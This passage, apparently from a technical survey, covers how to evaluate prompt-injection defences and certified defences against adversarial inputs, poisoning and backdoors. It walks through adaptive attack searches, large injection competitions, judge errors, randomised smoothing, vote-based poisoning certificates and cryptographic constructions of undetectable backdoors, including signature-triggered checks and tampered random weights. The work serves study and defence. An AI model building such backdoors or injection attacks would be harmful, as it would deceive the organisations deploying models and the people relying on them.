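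Nasr and colleagues conclude that the two defences that alter the prompt worked no better than having no defence. This matches the results for Gemini but not for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. With 80 tasks, that gap has a *z* of 3.6. But results varied a lot between runs of the search, and they expect that a larger search budget would also break GPT-5 Mini most of the time.

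People did better than the search program. At least one person broke each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attacked, while the program broke 69%. But this compares hundreds of people with a single run of the program. The best individual to attempt all 29 broke 75%.

The researchers did not attack CaMeL or similar designs, because the attacks were certain to fail against them in most of the chosen tasks. The results therefore apply to defences that depend on a model's judgement, and do not show how well restrictions enforced outside the model resist attack.

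### What a run of failed attacks proves

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts on Ana's assistant and none succeeds. The formula used earlier for the false alarms of Microsoft's scanner gives an upper limit on the true success rate *p* at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

A handy approximation is 3/*n* for *n* attempts without a success. If three of the 300 attempts succeed, the limit rises to about 2.6%.

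Repeating the same few attacks does not add independent evidence. If the 300 attempts are 30 emails sent ten times each, and the assistant always treats the same email the same way, the testers have made only 30 independent attempts, and the limit is about 10%.

A limit of 1% is less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker can try more than once. At a true rate of 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is

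1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To keep this chance below 5%, the rate per attempt must be at most about 0.05%. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 5,800 attempts with no successes.

Real attempts are rarely independent, because some goals are much harder for an attacker than others. CAISI tried five injection tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to only 80% after 25. CAISI recommends reporting results for each task separately, partly because the tasks also differ in harm. One task was to send a harmless email, and another was to steal the user's largest files and demand a ransom.

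### Attackers who search

All these calculations apply to an attacker who draws attacks at random from the same collection as the testers, but a real attacker can learn from each failure. Guessing a four-digit lock code can take 10,000 tries, but if the lock reveals which digits are right, 40 tries are enough, ten for each digit. A language model's replies can give similar hints, for example by discussing the injected instruction before rejecting it.

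Wallace and colleagues found that, given the same number of queries, an attacking model succeeded more often when it could revise each attempt after seeing the last result than when it made independent attempts. This advantage grew with the number of queries.

The attacker's ability matters too. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, had 16 agents search for attacks together, sharing notes and their best attempts. An attack succeeded if it made the target agent take a harmless action unrelated to the ordinary task it was working on. When Gemini 3.6 Flash ran the attacking agents, the target, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood 150 queries in all 100 test scenarios. Treated as 100 independent trials, this result would put the attack's success rate per scenario below about 3%. When Gemini 4 Argon ran the attacking agents, they broke 13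 of the scenarios within 150 queries and 34 within 320.

The 3% limit was valid only for the weaker attacker. More trials with that attacker would have made the estimate more precise, but wouldn't have shown how the model would fare against a stronger one. Random trials are still useful for estimating the risk from crude attacks sent to thousands of people without studying the target.

### Judges that mislabel the outcome

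Testers who run thousands of attacks often have a language model judge whether each one succeeded. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, compared such a judge with AgentDojo's own checks, which inspect what the agent did. The judge scored the agent's first response to guide the search for attacks. It caught every successful attack, but only 29% of the attacks on GPT-5 that it labelled successful had worked. On a small Qwen model, the figure was 52%.

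If *s* is the share of successful attacks that a judge recognises and *f* is the share of failed ones that it wrongly labels successful, the measured rate *m* and the true rate *p* are related by

*p* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Hofer's figures for GPT-5 imply that *s* was 1, *f* was about 0.15 and *m* was about 20%. The true rate was therefore (0.20 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15), or about 6%. Testers can estimate *s* and *f* by hand-checking a random sample of the judge's decisions.

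Successful attacks that the judge misses are more dangerous than false alarms, because they make a repair look safer than it is. If the judge misses half of them, 300 attempts with no recorded success are compatible with a true success rate as high as 2%, rather than 1%.

An attacking program can also exploit the scoring. In Nasr's tests of StruQ, the program learned to repeat a string many times, which made the model likely to echo it. This earned a high score but revealed little about the defence, so the researchers checked all the attacks by hand. Checks written in ordinary code are more reliable but can have bugs. CAISI's staff had to fix several bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios. In Nasr's competition, human judges settled appeals against the automatic results.

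### Old benchmarks and weak models

A public benchmark gets less informative as developers train on it, whether deliberately or because a web crawl picked up its text. The model can then recognise the benchmark's wording without being better at resisting other injections. Even a new benchmark can be too narrow. *PIArena* (2026), a comparison platform, found that defences that worked on one benchmark often failed on others.

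A model can also seem secure because it is too weak to carry out an attack. An injection that tells an agent to find a file, copy its contents and email them to a stranger will fail if the agent can't manage those steps. In Hofer's tests, a small Gemma model resisted attacks better than a Qwen model of the same size, but it also completed fewer ordinary tasks, so the researchers suspect that it resisted some attacks only because it couldn't carry them out.

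An attack can fail because the agent is unable to do the attacker's task, so a low attack success rate doesn't show that a defense works. AgentDojo checks for this by also giving the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary user request. Suppose an agent completes only 20% of these tasks when the user requests them, and attacks succeed 10% of the time. If every successful attack used a task the agent could do, half of the feasible attacks worked. The attack success rate could rise sharply if a developer later installed a more capable model and changed nothing else.

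Defences can make attacks impossible in a similar way. In some of Nasr's tasks, the Protect AI filter removed the secret that the attacker wanted because it mistook the secret for an attack. The researchers left those tasks out when they calculated its success rate.

### Large competitions

Competitions bring in many people with different ideas, which helps avoid relying on one program that keeps rewording the same trick. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that collected 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. Over 60,000 of the attacks succeeded.

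A later competition focused on indirect prompt injection and required each attack to leave no sign of itself in the agent's final answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The scenarios covered office tools, programming and operating a computer through its screen. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite the low success rate per attempt against Opus 4.5, contestants found a working attack against it in 13 of 37 scenarios.

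The researchers then ran a selection of successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others, but none that had succeeded against a Qwen model worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who tests a strong model with attacks collected on a weak one will therefore probably overestimate its resistance. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

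Many successful attacks failed when researchers repeated them on the same model, so one failed replay of a saved attack after an update is weak evidence that the update worked. If the update changed nothing, an attack that works half the time has a 50% chance of failing one replay, but only a 3% chance of failing five in a row.

Dziemian and colleagues kept most of the attacks private and planned to repeat the competition with new scenarios. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five further rounds up to August 2026. Kurakin and colleagues report that by autumn, attacks from the competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Their own search then found attacks that worked on one of those Gemini models in a third of the competition's scenarios, so a model that resisted the competition's attacks was still vulnerable to new ones.

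*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine defensive set-ups using more than 20,000 attacks from a program that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all revealed every secret the researchers gave them. Only application code that checked each answer before the user saw it prevented all leaks, over 15,000 attacks. Such code can protect a secret it is programmed to recognise, but checking answers would not stop an agent from sending an unwanted email.

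### Whether unlimited attackers overstate the risk

A company's mail assistant may face weaker attacks than these tests use, since real attackers may not make 800 queries or show as much ingenuity as competition contestants. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injected message, because their contestants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Real attackers rarely have that information. Attacks developed on an accessible model may also fail on the real target. In Hofer's tests, attacks that used a small Qwen model's gradients succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

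Kurakin's main tests also ran without the defences that Google normally puts around its models. In a smaller test with those defences on, a weaker attacking model broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in only 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries. The scenarios and query limits differed from those in the main tests, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the extra defences contributed.

However, many of the attacks in these studies took little effort. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search by Nasr and colleagues typically needed 13 to 46 queries to succeed once, depending on the defence. An attacker can make those queries on a private account with the same product, and the victim's company then sees only the finished email. Limits on the number of attempts help only if the attacker has to practise on the company's own system. Attackers can also reuse a template that works in many situations and requires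 little knowledge of the victim.

The objection is therefore a good reason to choose a realistic budget, but not to hide the defence from testers or limit them to old attacks. A company could report one success rate for crude attacks sent in bulk and another for a skilled attacker who has studied its assistant. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are worth having against crude attacks. If the skilled attacker's success rate is high, the assistant should not be able to make payments without someone's approval, even if crude attacks rarely succeed.

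## Proving that a bounded attack cannot succeed

A long run of failed attacks never rules out a cleverer attacker. For some attacks a defender can do better with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no attack within a stated limit changes a given output. If *x* is a picture and *S* is the set of all pictures that the attacker could turn it into, the certificate is a proof that

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ in *S*

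The same setup applies to poisoning, where *S* contains every version of the training data that the attacker could produce. The proof covers all of *S*, so it holds against adaptive attackers and against methods that nobody has invented yet.

A certificate applies to one input at a time, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate at the chosen limit. Unlike accuracy measured against known attacks, certified accuracy can't fall when someone finds a better attack within that limit. An input without a certificate may still be safe, because faster, conservative methods are sometimes inconclusive. Exact methods settle every case if they have enough time.

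### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into one that comes with certificates. The defender makes many copies of the incoming picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move the picture before that label can change. In the two-class form, the safe radius is

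*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p* is the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness.

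The proof works because changing a picture by δ shifts its whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily and most of the votes stay the same. In the worst case, the boundary between the two labels is a flat wall at right angles to the shift. Even then, the leading label keeps a share of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖δ‖/σ)

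In the example, a shift of 0.3 leaves the label with at least 75% of the votes, and its share cannot fall to 50% until the shift reaches 0.64. The formula is still safe with more than two labels because it assumes that all the other votes go to a single label. If the second most common label has only 5% of the votes, a more general version of the formula gives a radius of 0.73 instead of 0.64.

Nobody can compute *p* exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies. If 90,300 of them get the leading label, *p* is at least 0.9 with 99.9% confidence, so the certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the method can certify a radius of only about 1.9 at this noise level. Each certificate for an ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. Classifying a picture without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the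 vote was too close to decide the label for 12% of pictures, and an attacker may be able to force such close votes.

Adding more noise allows larger certified radii but makes the pictures harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, using a classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3, they certified 12%, using a classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 44%.

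A radius of 0.64 is small. An ImageNet picture in the usual format has 150,528 numbers, and within that radius an attacker can change all of them equally by less than half a brightness level out of 255, or change a single one by 163 levels. The certificate therefore covers an invisible change to the whole picture or a large change to part of one pixel, but not stickers on a stop sign.

### Following ranges through a network

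Bound propagation takes the network as it is and calculates which outputs are possible. Consider a network with two inputs and two neurons of the kind called ReLU, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero:

*h*₁ = ReLU(2*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.8)

score = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂ − 0.2

A positive score means "stop sign". For the input (0.6, 0.2), the score is 0.8. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.1, *x*₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and *x*₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. Then *h*₁ is at least 0.7 and *h*₂ is at most 0.2, so the score is at least 0.7 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.1. This positive lower bound is a certificate that no attack within that limit can change the classification.

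If the attacker can change each input by 0.2, *h*₁ can fall to 0.4 and *h*₂ can rise to 0.4. The same calculation gives a lowest score of −0.6, which doesn't show whether the attack can succeed. The true lowest score is higher because *h*₁ is lowest when *x*₁ is 0.4 and *h*₂ is highest when *x*₁ is 0.8, and *x*₁ can't have both values at once.

A better method tracks how each neuron depends on the inputs. The number entering the second neuron, *z* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.8, now lies between −0.4 and 0.4. Over that range, ReLU(*z*) never exceeds the straight line 0.5*z* + 0.2. Replacing *h*₂ with this line shows that the score is at least *x*₁ − 2*x*₂ + 0.2. The lowest value of that expression is −0.2, which is closer but still inconclusive.

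The last resort is to split the problem into two cases by the sign of *z*. If *z* is negative, *h*₂ is zero and the score is 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 0.2. If *z* is positive, the score is 1.4 − 3*x*₂. The score is at least 0.2 in both cases, so the input is certified safe. Splitting gives exact answers, but each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce over a billion.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

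Programs that verify neural networks compete every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property to check and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with splitting, solved 3,164 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, solved 3,108.

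The percentage depends on which problems people submitted, and the networks were small by current standards. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks had 13,000 weights and five inputs, and the image classifiers for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet had 2.5 to 3.8 million weights. Another classifier had 138 million, but in some of its problems the attacker could change only a single pixel. Large language models have billions of weights, while the vision transformers, which are built from the same kind of layer, had at most 76,000 because their designers had shrunk them to make verification feasible.

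Networks are easier to verify if developers train them for it (certified training), for example by rewarding tight ranges as well as correct answers. One set of problems used CIFAR-10 classifiers trained this way. With a limit of 2/255 per pixel value, the better of two networks had a certified accuracy of 66% and an ordinary accuracy of 84%. With a limit of 8/255, the figures were 35% and 57%. By comparison, Bartoldson's adversarially trained classifier resisted known attacks on 74% of pictures at the same limit. The verifier ran out of time on only 1.3% of the pictures at 8/255, so most of this gap must come from the networks themselves rather than from undecided cases.

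A certificate is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. The organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from one tool, 58 from another and one from the winner. A tool called Agate had 955, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Rounding causes subtler errors, because many proofs treat numbers as exact. A score that is barely positive in the proof can come out negative when a computer calculates it. The organisers want tools to eventually supply proofs that other software can check.

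### Voting among models trained on separate data

Certificates against poisoning need a different approach, because one bad example can influence every weight in a model. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits that influence by using a fixed rule to assign each example to one of *k* parts, based on the example's own contents. As in SISA, a training method that reduces the retraining needed to delete data, each part gets its own model and the models vote on every input.

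Inserting or deleting one example affects only one part, so it can change only one vote. Suppose 250 models vote on a picture, and "stop sign" gets 150 votes, "speed limit" gets 60 and other labels share the remaining 40. Each vote that the attacker moves from the leader to the runner-up closes the gap of 90 by two. After 45 changes, both labels have 105 votes. The result therefore survives 45 insertions or deletions if ties favour the leader, and 44 otherwise. In general, it survives

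⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*) / 2⌋

changes, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the two vote counts, *t* is 0 if ties favour the leader and 1 if they don't, and the brackets mean rounding down. Altering an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may belong to a different part. The result would survive 22 of those.

The developer can calculate this without clean data. If the training set contains up to 45 inserted examples, removing them all would not change the answer for this picture. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the protection extends to backdoors, provided the trigger doesn't also fool models trained on clean data.

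The table gives some of Levine and Feizi's results. The last column is the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes at 50% certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
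| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |

More models allow larger leads in the vote, but each model learns from less data. Training on so little data works for handwritten digits, which a model can learn from a few dozen examples. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 70%, compared with about 95% for an ordinary network. The guarantee there covered nine changes in 50,000 pictures, whereas Han's tests of data cleaning used 500 poisoned pictures. A guarantee against the 250 documents in Souly's experiments would require a lead of 500 votes, and so at least 500 models.

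Guarantees are much stronger under a narrower threat model, in which the attacker can change labels but not pictures. Every model can then safely learn general features from all the pictures and use the labels only from its own part of the data. With 1,000 models, the guarantee held for half the CIFAR-10 test pictures against 392 changed labels, and accuracy was 89%.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets better guarantees by using each example to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least *n* clean examples to learn, no method can tolerate more than roughly *N*/*n* poisoned examples in a training set of size *N*. If this is right, voting with the most data-efficient models is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

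### Bounding a whole training run

Certified gradient training calculates how poisoned data could affect an ordinary training run, whereas voting changes how a developer trains and runs a model. Abstract Gradient Training, the best-known version, applies bound propagation to the weights by keeping a range of possible values for each weight and updating that range at every step.

Suppose a weight is 2, the step size is 0.1 and a batch contains ten examples, each with a slope of 1. An attacker can replace one example, but every slope must lie between −5 and 5. The average slope then lies between 0.4 and 1.4, so after the step the weight lies between 1.86 and 1.96. The next step must account for every weight in that range and for further tampering, so the ranges tend to widen. After training, the verifier runs a test input through the network with a range in place of each weight. If the ranges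 are too wide, the verifier cannot rule out any label and so proves nothing about the prediction.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) avoid this widening in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*. They write the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one set of equations, with yes-or-no variables marking which examples the attacker changes. A standard optimisation program then searches for the strongest possible attack. If the search finishes, it produces both that attack and an exact guarantee.

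This has worked only on very small problems. The February 2026 experiments used three datasets with 80, 100 and 320 training examples, and models with a single linear layer. Each run was limited to one hour and eight processor threads. On the set of 100 examples, the solver found the exact worst case for up to five changed labels but ran out of time for six or more. The number of ways to choose which labels to change rises from about 75 million for five labels to 1.2 billion for six. A run that stops early still gives a valid guarantee, though it may be too pessimistic. Existing range-based methods could guarantee only 0% accuracy on these problems. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the datasets, which gives each example a large influence.

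Both methods assume that training starts from known weights and uses the examples in a known order. The certificate applies only to that run, so a developer who retrains with a different random seed needs a new certificate.

### Answers that one bad passage can't change

An application that retrieves documents can also use voting, without training extra models. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, RobustRAG. The language model answers the question separately from each retrieved passage, so a malicious passage can corrupt only the answer based on it.

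For multiple-choice questions, the answer from each passage counts as one vote. Suppose the application retrieves ten passages, one of which may be malicious. If six of the nine benign passages lead to "Everest" and two to "K2", the malicious one can add only one vote for K2, so Everest still wins by six votes to three.

Free-form answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Everest" and "the highest is Mount Everest". RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each word once per answer and discards the rare ones. The model then answers the question again using only the remaining keywords. Suppose a word must appear in at least three answers to be kept, and the answers from the honest passages contain "Everest" six times, "Nepal" twice and "Fuji" never. One malicious passage can raise "Nepal" to three but "Fuji" only to one, so the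 model will receive either "Everest" alone or "Everest" and "Nepal". If it answers correctly in both cases, no single malicious passage can make it answer wrongly.

In tests with ten passages, one of them malicious, RobustRAG had a certified accuracy of 69% to 71% on multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% on short free-form ones. Without an attack, it was usually about as accurate as the ordinary system. It reduced the success rate of real attacks, including prompt injection, from over 90% in the worst cases to 15% or less. Answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long. The guarantee no longer held when half the passages were malicious.

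These certificates come from a test in which the researchers knew the correct answers and which passages were honest. Someone asking a new question knows neither, so they benefit from the design but get no certificate for their answer. Certified accuracy on 100 test questions is only an estimate of how often such answers are safe. The guarantee also depends on the search engine returning no more than the assumed number of malicious passages. The guarantee covers the text of an answer, whereas systems such as CaMeL give guarantees about an agent's actions.

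### Certificates for large language models

Several papers from 2026 apply smoothing and voting to large language models. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends voting to models that write text one token at a time. Because most changes to a text are harmless, the paper separates stability, a guarantee that poison can't change the output at all, from validity, a guarantee that poison can't produce a particular harmful output.

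Suppose 100 models vote on the next token in a payment instruction, and Bob's account number gets 60 votes, Ana's gets 25 and a criminal's gets 15. Moving 18 votes from Bob to Ana would send the payment to her, by 43 votes to 42. Sending it to the criminal would take 23 moved votes, for a result of 38 to 37. Stealing the payment therefore requires changing more votes than misdirecting it to Ana. Longer texts need more careful analysis, because changing one token alters the input for all the later ones.

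Ghitu and Wicker report validity certificates for an agent's tool calls when an attacker modifies up to 0.5% of the dataset. In ordinary backdoor tests, voting among the models lowered the attack success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. The method covers only the data used for fine-tuning, not a backdoor already present in the base model. Every model must also run for each token, and Ghitu and Wicker describe the resulting delay as an open problem.

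Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, use a form of smoothing that deletes random parts of a prompt instead of adding noise. The guarantee limits how many parts an attacker can change. For example, suppose a defender keeps 20 random words of a 100-word request and hides the rest, many times over. If an attacker has replaced three words, the chance that a sample contains none of them is

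(80 × 79 × 78) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 51%

In the unaffected samples, the model receives the same text as it would without the attack, so the attacker can affect at most 49% of the votes. If the model refuses the original request in 99.5% of samples, it will still refuse the altered one in more than half. If the attacker replaces four words, the share of unaffected samples falls to 40%, which is too low to guarantee a majority of refusals.

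Cheng and colleagues report that their method cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2% and kept 94.1% of normal performance. Those figures were measured against particular attacks, and the certificate covers only changes to a limited number of parts. Later work on such guarantees includes *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), which describes a method that needs only a model's outputs, and *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026), which is about conversations with several turns.

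### Choosing the right limit

A certificate guarantees that an answer stays the same, which is useful only if the answer was right. A backdoored classifier can have a large safe radius around a picture with the trigger, in which case it keeps giving the attacker's label when the picture changes slightly.

The limit also has to match what an attacker can do. For poisoning, the developer needs an upper limit on the number of bad examples, which records of the data's origin can sometimes provide. If a supplier contributed 40 examples and the vote survives 45 insertions, the developer can tell without inspecting the examples that the answer would be the same without them, even if all 40 were poisoned.

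There is no agreed way to measure the size of an attack on text. If size is the number of changed words, a polite rewording of a request counts as a large change even though it means the same thing. Adding "not" changes only one word but can reverse the meaning, and a certificate that the answer stays the same would then guarantee a mistake. A certificate that covers only a few changed words also doesn't cover an injected paragraph.

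One set of problems in the 2026 competition, safeNLP, is meant to measure meaning instead. Its designers took sentences, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and generated rewrites by changing letters, words or the whole phrasing. They converted each version into 30 numbers and drew the smallest box that contained all the versions of a sentence. A verifier checks whether a classifier with about 4,000 weights gives the same label everywhere in the box. The designers suggest using such small verified classifiers as filters in front of larger systems. But an attacker can still get past the guarantee by finding a wording that falls outside the box, and the certificate doesn't cover the much larger model that turns sentences into numbers.

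## Whether every backdoor can be found or removed

Certificates limit what an attacker can achieve by changing an input or part of the training data. They offer little to a company that let somebody else train its model, because a malicious trainer can put anything into the weights. Tests of scanners and repairs cover only the backdoors that the testers tried, so some researchers have used methods from cryptography and learning theory to look for proofs about whether every backdoor can be found or removed.

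*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm plants a backdoor, then secretly sells applicants instructions for changing a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves the loan.

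The bank would like to do four things. Detecting the backdoor means telling the classifier apart from one that an honest firm trained. Finding a trigger means producing an application that sets the backdoor off. Reconstructing the rule means being able to tell whether any given application would set the backdoor off. Removing the backdoor means obtaining a classifier that no longer responds to it. A proof that one of these is impossible does not show that the others are.

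### A lock that only the trainer can open

The simplest of these backdoors uses a digital signature, the same tool that lets a publisher vouch for a list of hashes. The signer uses a secret key to turn a message into a signature that is valid only for that message, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check it. Nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce a valid signature, even after seeing signatures on other messages.

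The backdoored classifier runs a signature check alongside the ordinary model. The check treats one part of the application as a message and another as its signature. Ordinary applications almost never contain a valid signature, so the classifier passes normal tests. When the firm's customer fills in digits that form a valid signature, the check overrides the model's answer.

This method works for any model, provided that secure digital signatures exist. If the bank can only query the model, no efficient test will detect the backdoor. (A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.) Even with the weights, the bank cannot efficiently find any application on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Seeing some triggered applications doesn't help anyone make new ones.

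Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that anyone who inspects the weights can easily discover the check. A bank with white-box access could therefore detect this backdoor, and probably remove the check, even though it could never trigger the backdoor. Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) describe similar backdoors for transformers, the kind of network behind language models, in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*. A defender cannot trigger these backdoors before deployment even with full white-box access, but Draguns and colleagues acknowledge that they are "not completely undetectable".

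Fine-tuning may not remove such a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that a trainer can rewrite any network, adding one layer, so that it gives the same answers but all its training gradients are zero. Further training then changes nothing, whatever the data. However, a network that never changes during training would look suspicious, and the proof doesn't cover repairs that edit or delete weights directly.

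### Backdoors that survive a full inspection

The 2022 paper also proves a stronger result, that no efficient test can detect certain backdoors even given the weights and the training data. The proof covers only two simple kinds of network, random Fourier feature models and random ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In both, the first layer's weights are random numbers, and training sets only the last layer. The malicious firm uses the agreed data and training program but tampers with the random numbers so that they contain a pattern it can exploit but still look random to everyone else.

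The proof shows that any efficient program for detecting the tampering would solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. For random Fourier features, the problem is to find short distances in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much post-quantum encryption relies on the same problem. For ReLU networks, the problem is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network. If cryptographers are right, the result applies to every efficient scanner, including those not yet invented. The guarantee for ReLU networks is somewhat weaker, because a detector's possible advantage over guessing shrinks more slowly than cryptographers usually require.

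An undetectable backdoor can still have weaknesses. The firm triggers the Fourier version by adding the same secret change to any input, so a bank that obtains one triggered application and its original can work out the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an outsider without the key can efficiently mount stronger attacks on that model than the firm can with the key.

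In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built such a backdoor with standard scientific software. Their statistical tests of the weights and outputs found no difference from clean models. Passing a few tests is much weaker evidence of undetectability than the proof, which rests on a hardness assumption they did not examine. Their work mainly shows that an attacker would not need special cryptographic tools to build the backdoor.

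### Extending the proofs to larger networks

Bogdanov and colleagues describe a backdoor for deep networks that no test can reliably detect, even with unlimited computing time. It requires a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, later layers that don't stretch or shrink distances too much, and inputs that are whole numbers, such as pixel values. Someone with the backdoor's key can then change any input considerably while barely changing the output, which nobody else can do efficiently. This might help someone fool a system that compares outputs to decide whether two pictures match, but it doesn't let an attacker choose the label a classifier gives.

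Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, prove an undetectability result for pretrained image classifiers, again under a hardness assumption. However, they compare the backdoored model with a clean model that has random noise added to its weights. Eggen and colleagues call the added noise a strong assumption, because training does not naturally produce such a model. The proof therefore does not rule out a test that could distinguish the backdoored model from the original model without the noise. Eggen and colleagues plant backdoors in similar networks, but only conjecture that detecting them is infeasible.

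*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) gives a white-box result on undetectable backdoors in language models that relies on obfuscation. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with the same behaviour it came from. The result holds only if the honest developer also obfuscates the model, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider such constructions far from practical.

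### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A bank that cannot detect a backdoor in advance might still recognise a triggered application when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker first picks a clean function from a known class, such as decision trees of limited size. The trigger is then drawn at random. The attacker picks a second, backdoored function from the same class that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the first on all but a small share ε of inputs. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must say which.

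With unlimited computing time, the defender's success depends on the class's VC dimension *d*, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The chance of a wrong answer is roughly proportional to *d*ε, so defence works when ε is far below 1/*d*.

A defender can test whether an input is a backdoor trigger by learning from the suspect function itself. Suppose the attacker has changed the function's output on one input in a million. The defender draws up to 200,000 random inputs, labels them with the suspect function and learns to predict the label of the input being tested. The chance that the sample includes an input with a changed output is at most 20%. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function's answer, the input is probably the trigger.

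If an efficient program can learn the class, the defence is efficient too. Defence can also be easier than learning. In a decision tree over yes-or-no inputs, each question halves the share of random inputs that continue down a given path, so only about one in a million reaches a given endpoint 20 questions deep. Suppose the clean tree has 1,000 endpoints and the backdoored tree differs from it on at most one input in 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. Because so few answers differ, the trigger's paths through the two trees must contain at least 40 questions in total. In the clean tree, a random input has at most a 0.1% chance of reaching an endpoint 20 or more questions deep. The defender can therefore flag any input that passes through 20 or more questions, and will rarely miss a trigger or flag a normal input.

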